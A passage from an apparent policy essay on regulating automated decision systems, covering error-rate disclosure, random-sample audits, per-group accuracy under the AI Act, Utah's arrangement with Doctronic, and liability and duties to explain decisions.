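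The threshold and the rate do not show how often the software is wrong when it decides alone, so the operator would also have to disclose that error rate, measured on a random sample of automated cases, and how many errors its reviewers miss. Publishing exact thresholds could help fraudsters avoid review, so some of these figures might have to go only to a regulator.

Independent audits would make the figures more trustworthy, since an operator that measures its own errors has an incentive to undercount them. A few hundred random cases can be enough (see the section on automated raters), though each group that might fare worse than average needs its own sample. The AI Act already requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems to include accuracy for specific groups, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, so auditors could check those figures. Utah's agreement with Doctronic also relies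 on sampling in its last phase, but the doctors who reviewed the early cases worked for the company.

Audits can reveal a high error rate, but they don't compensate the people affected. Liability does, and it gives the operator a reason to choose a stricter threshold without a regulator setting one. But a wrongly refused borrower may assume the refusal was correct, or the loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. Duties to explain decisions strengthen liability because they help people discover and prove errors.
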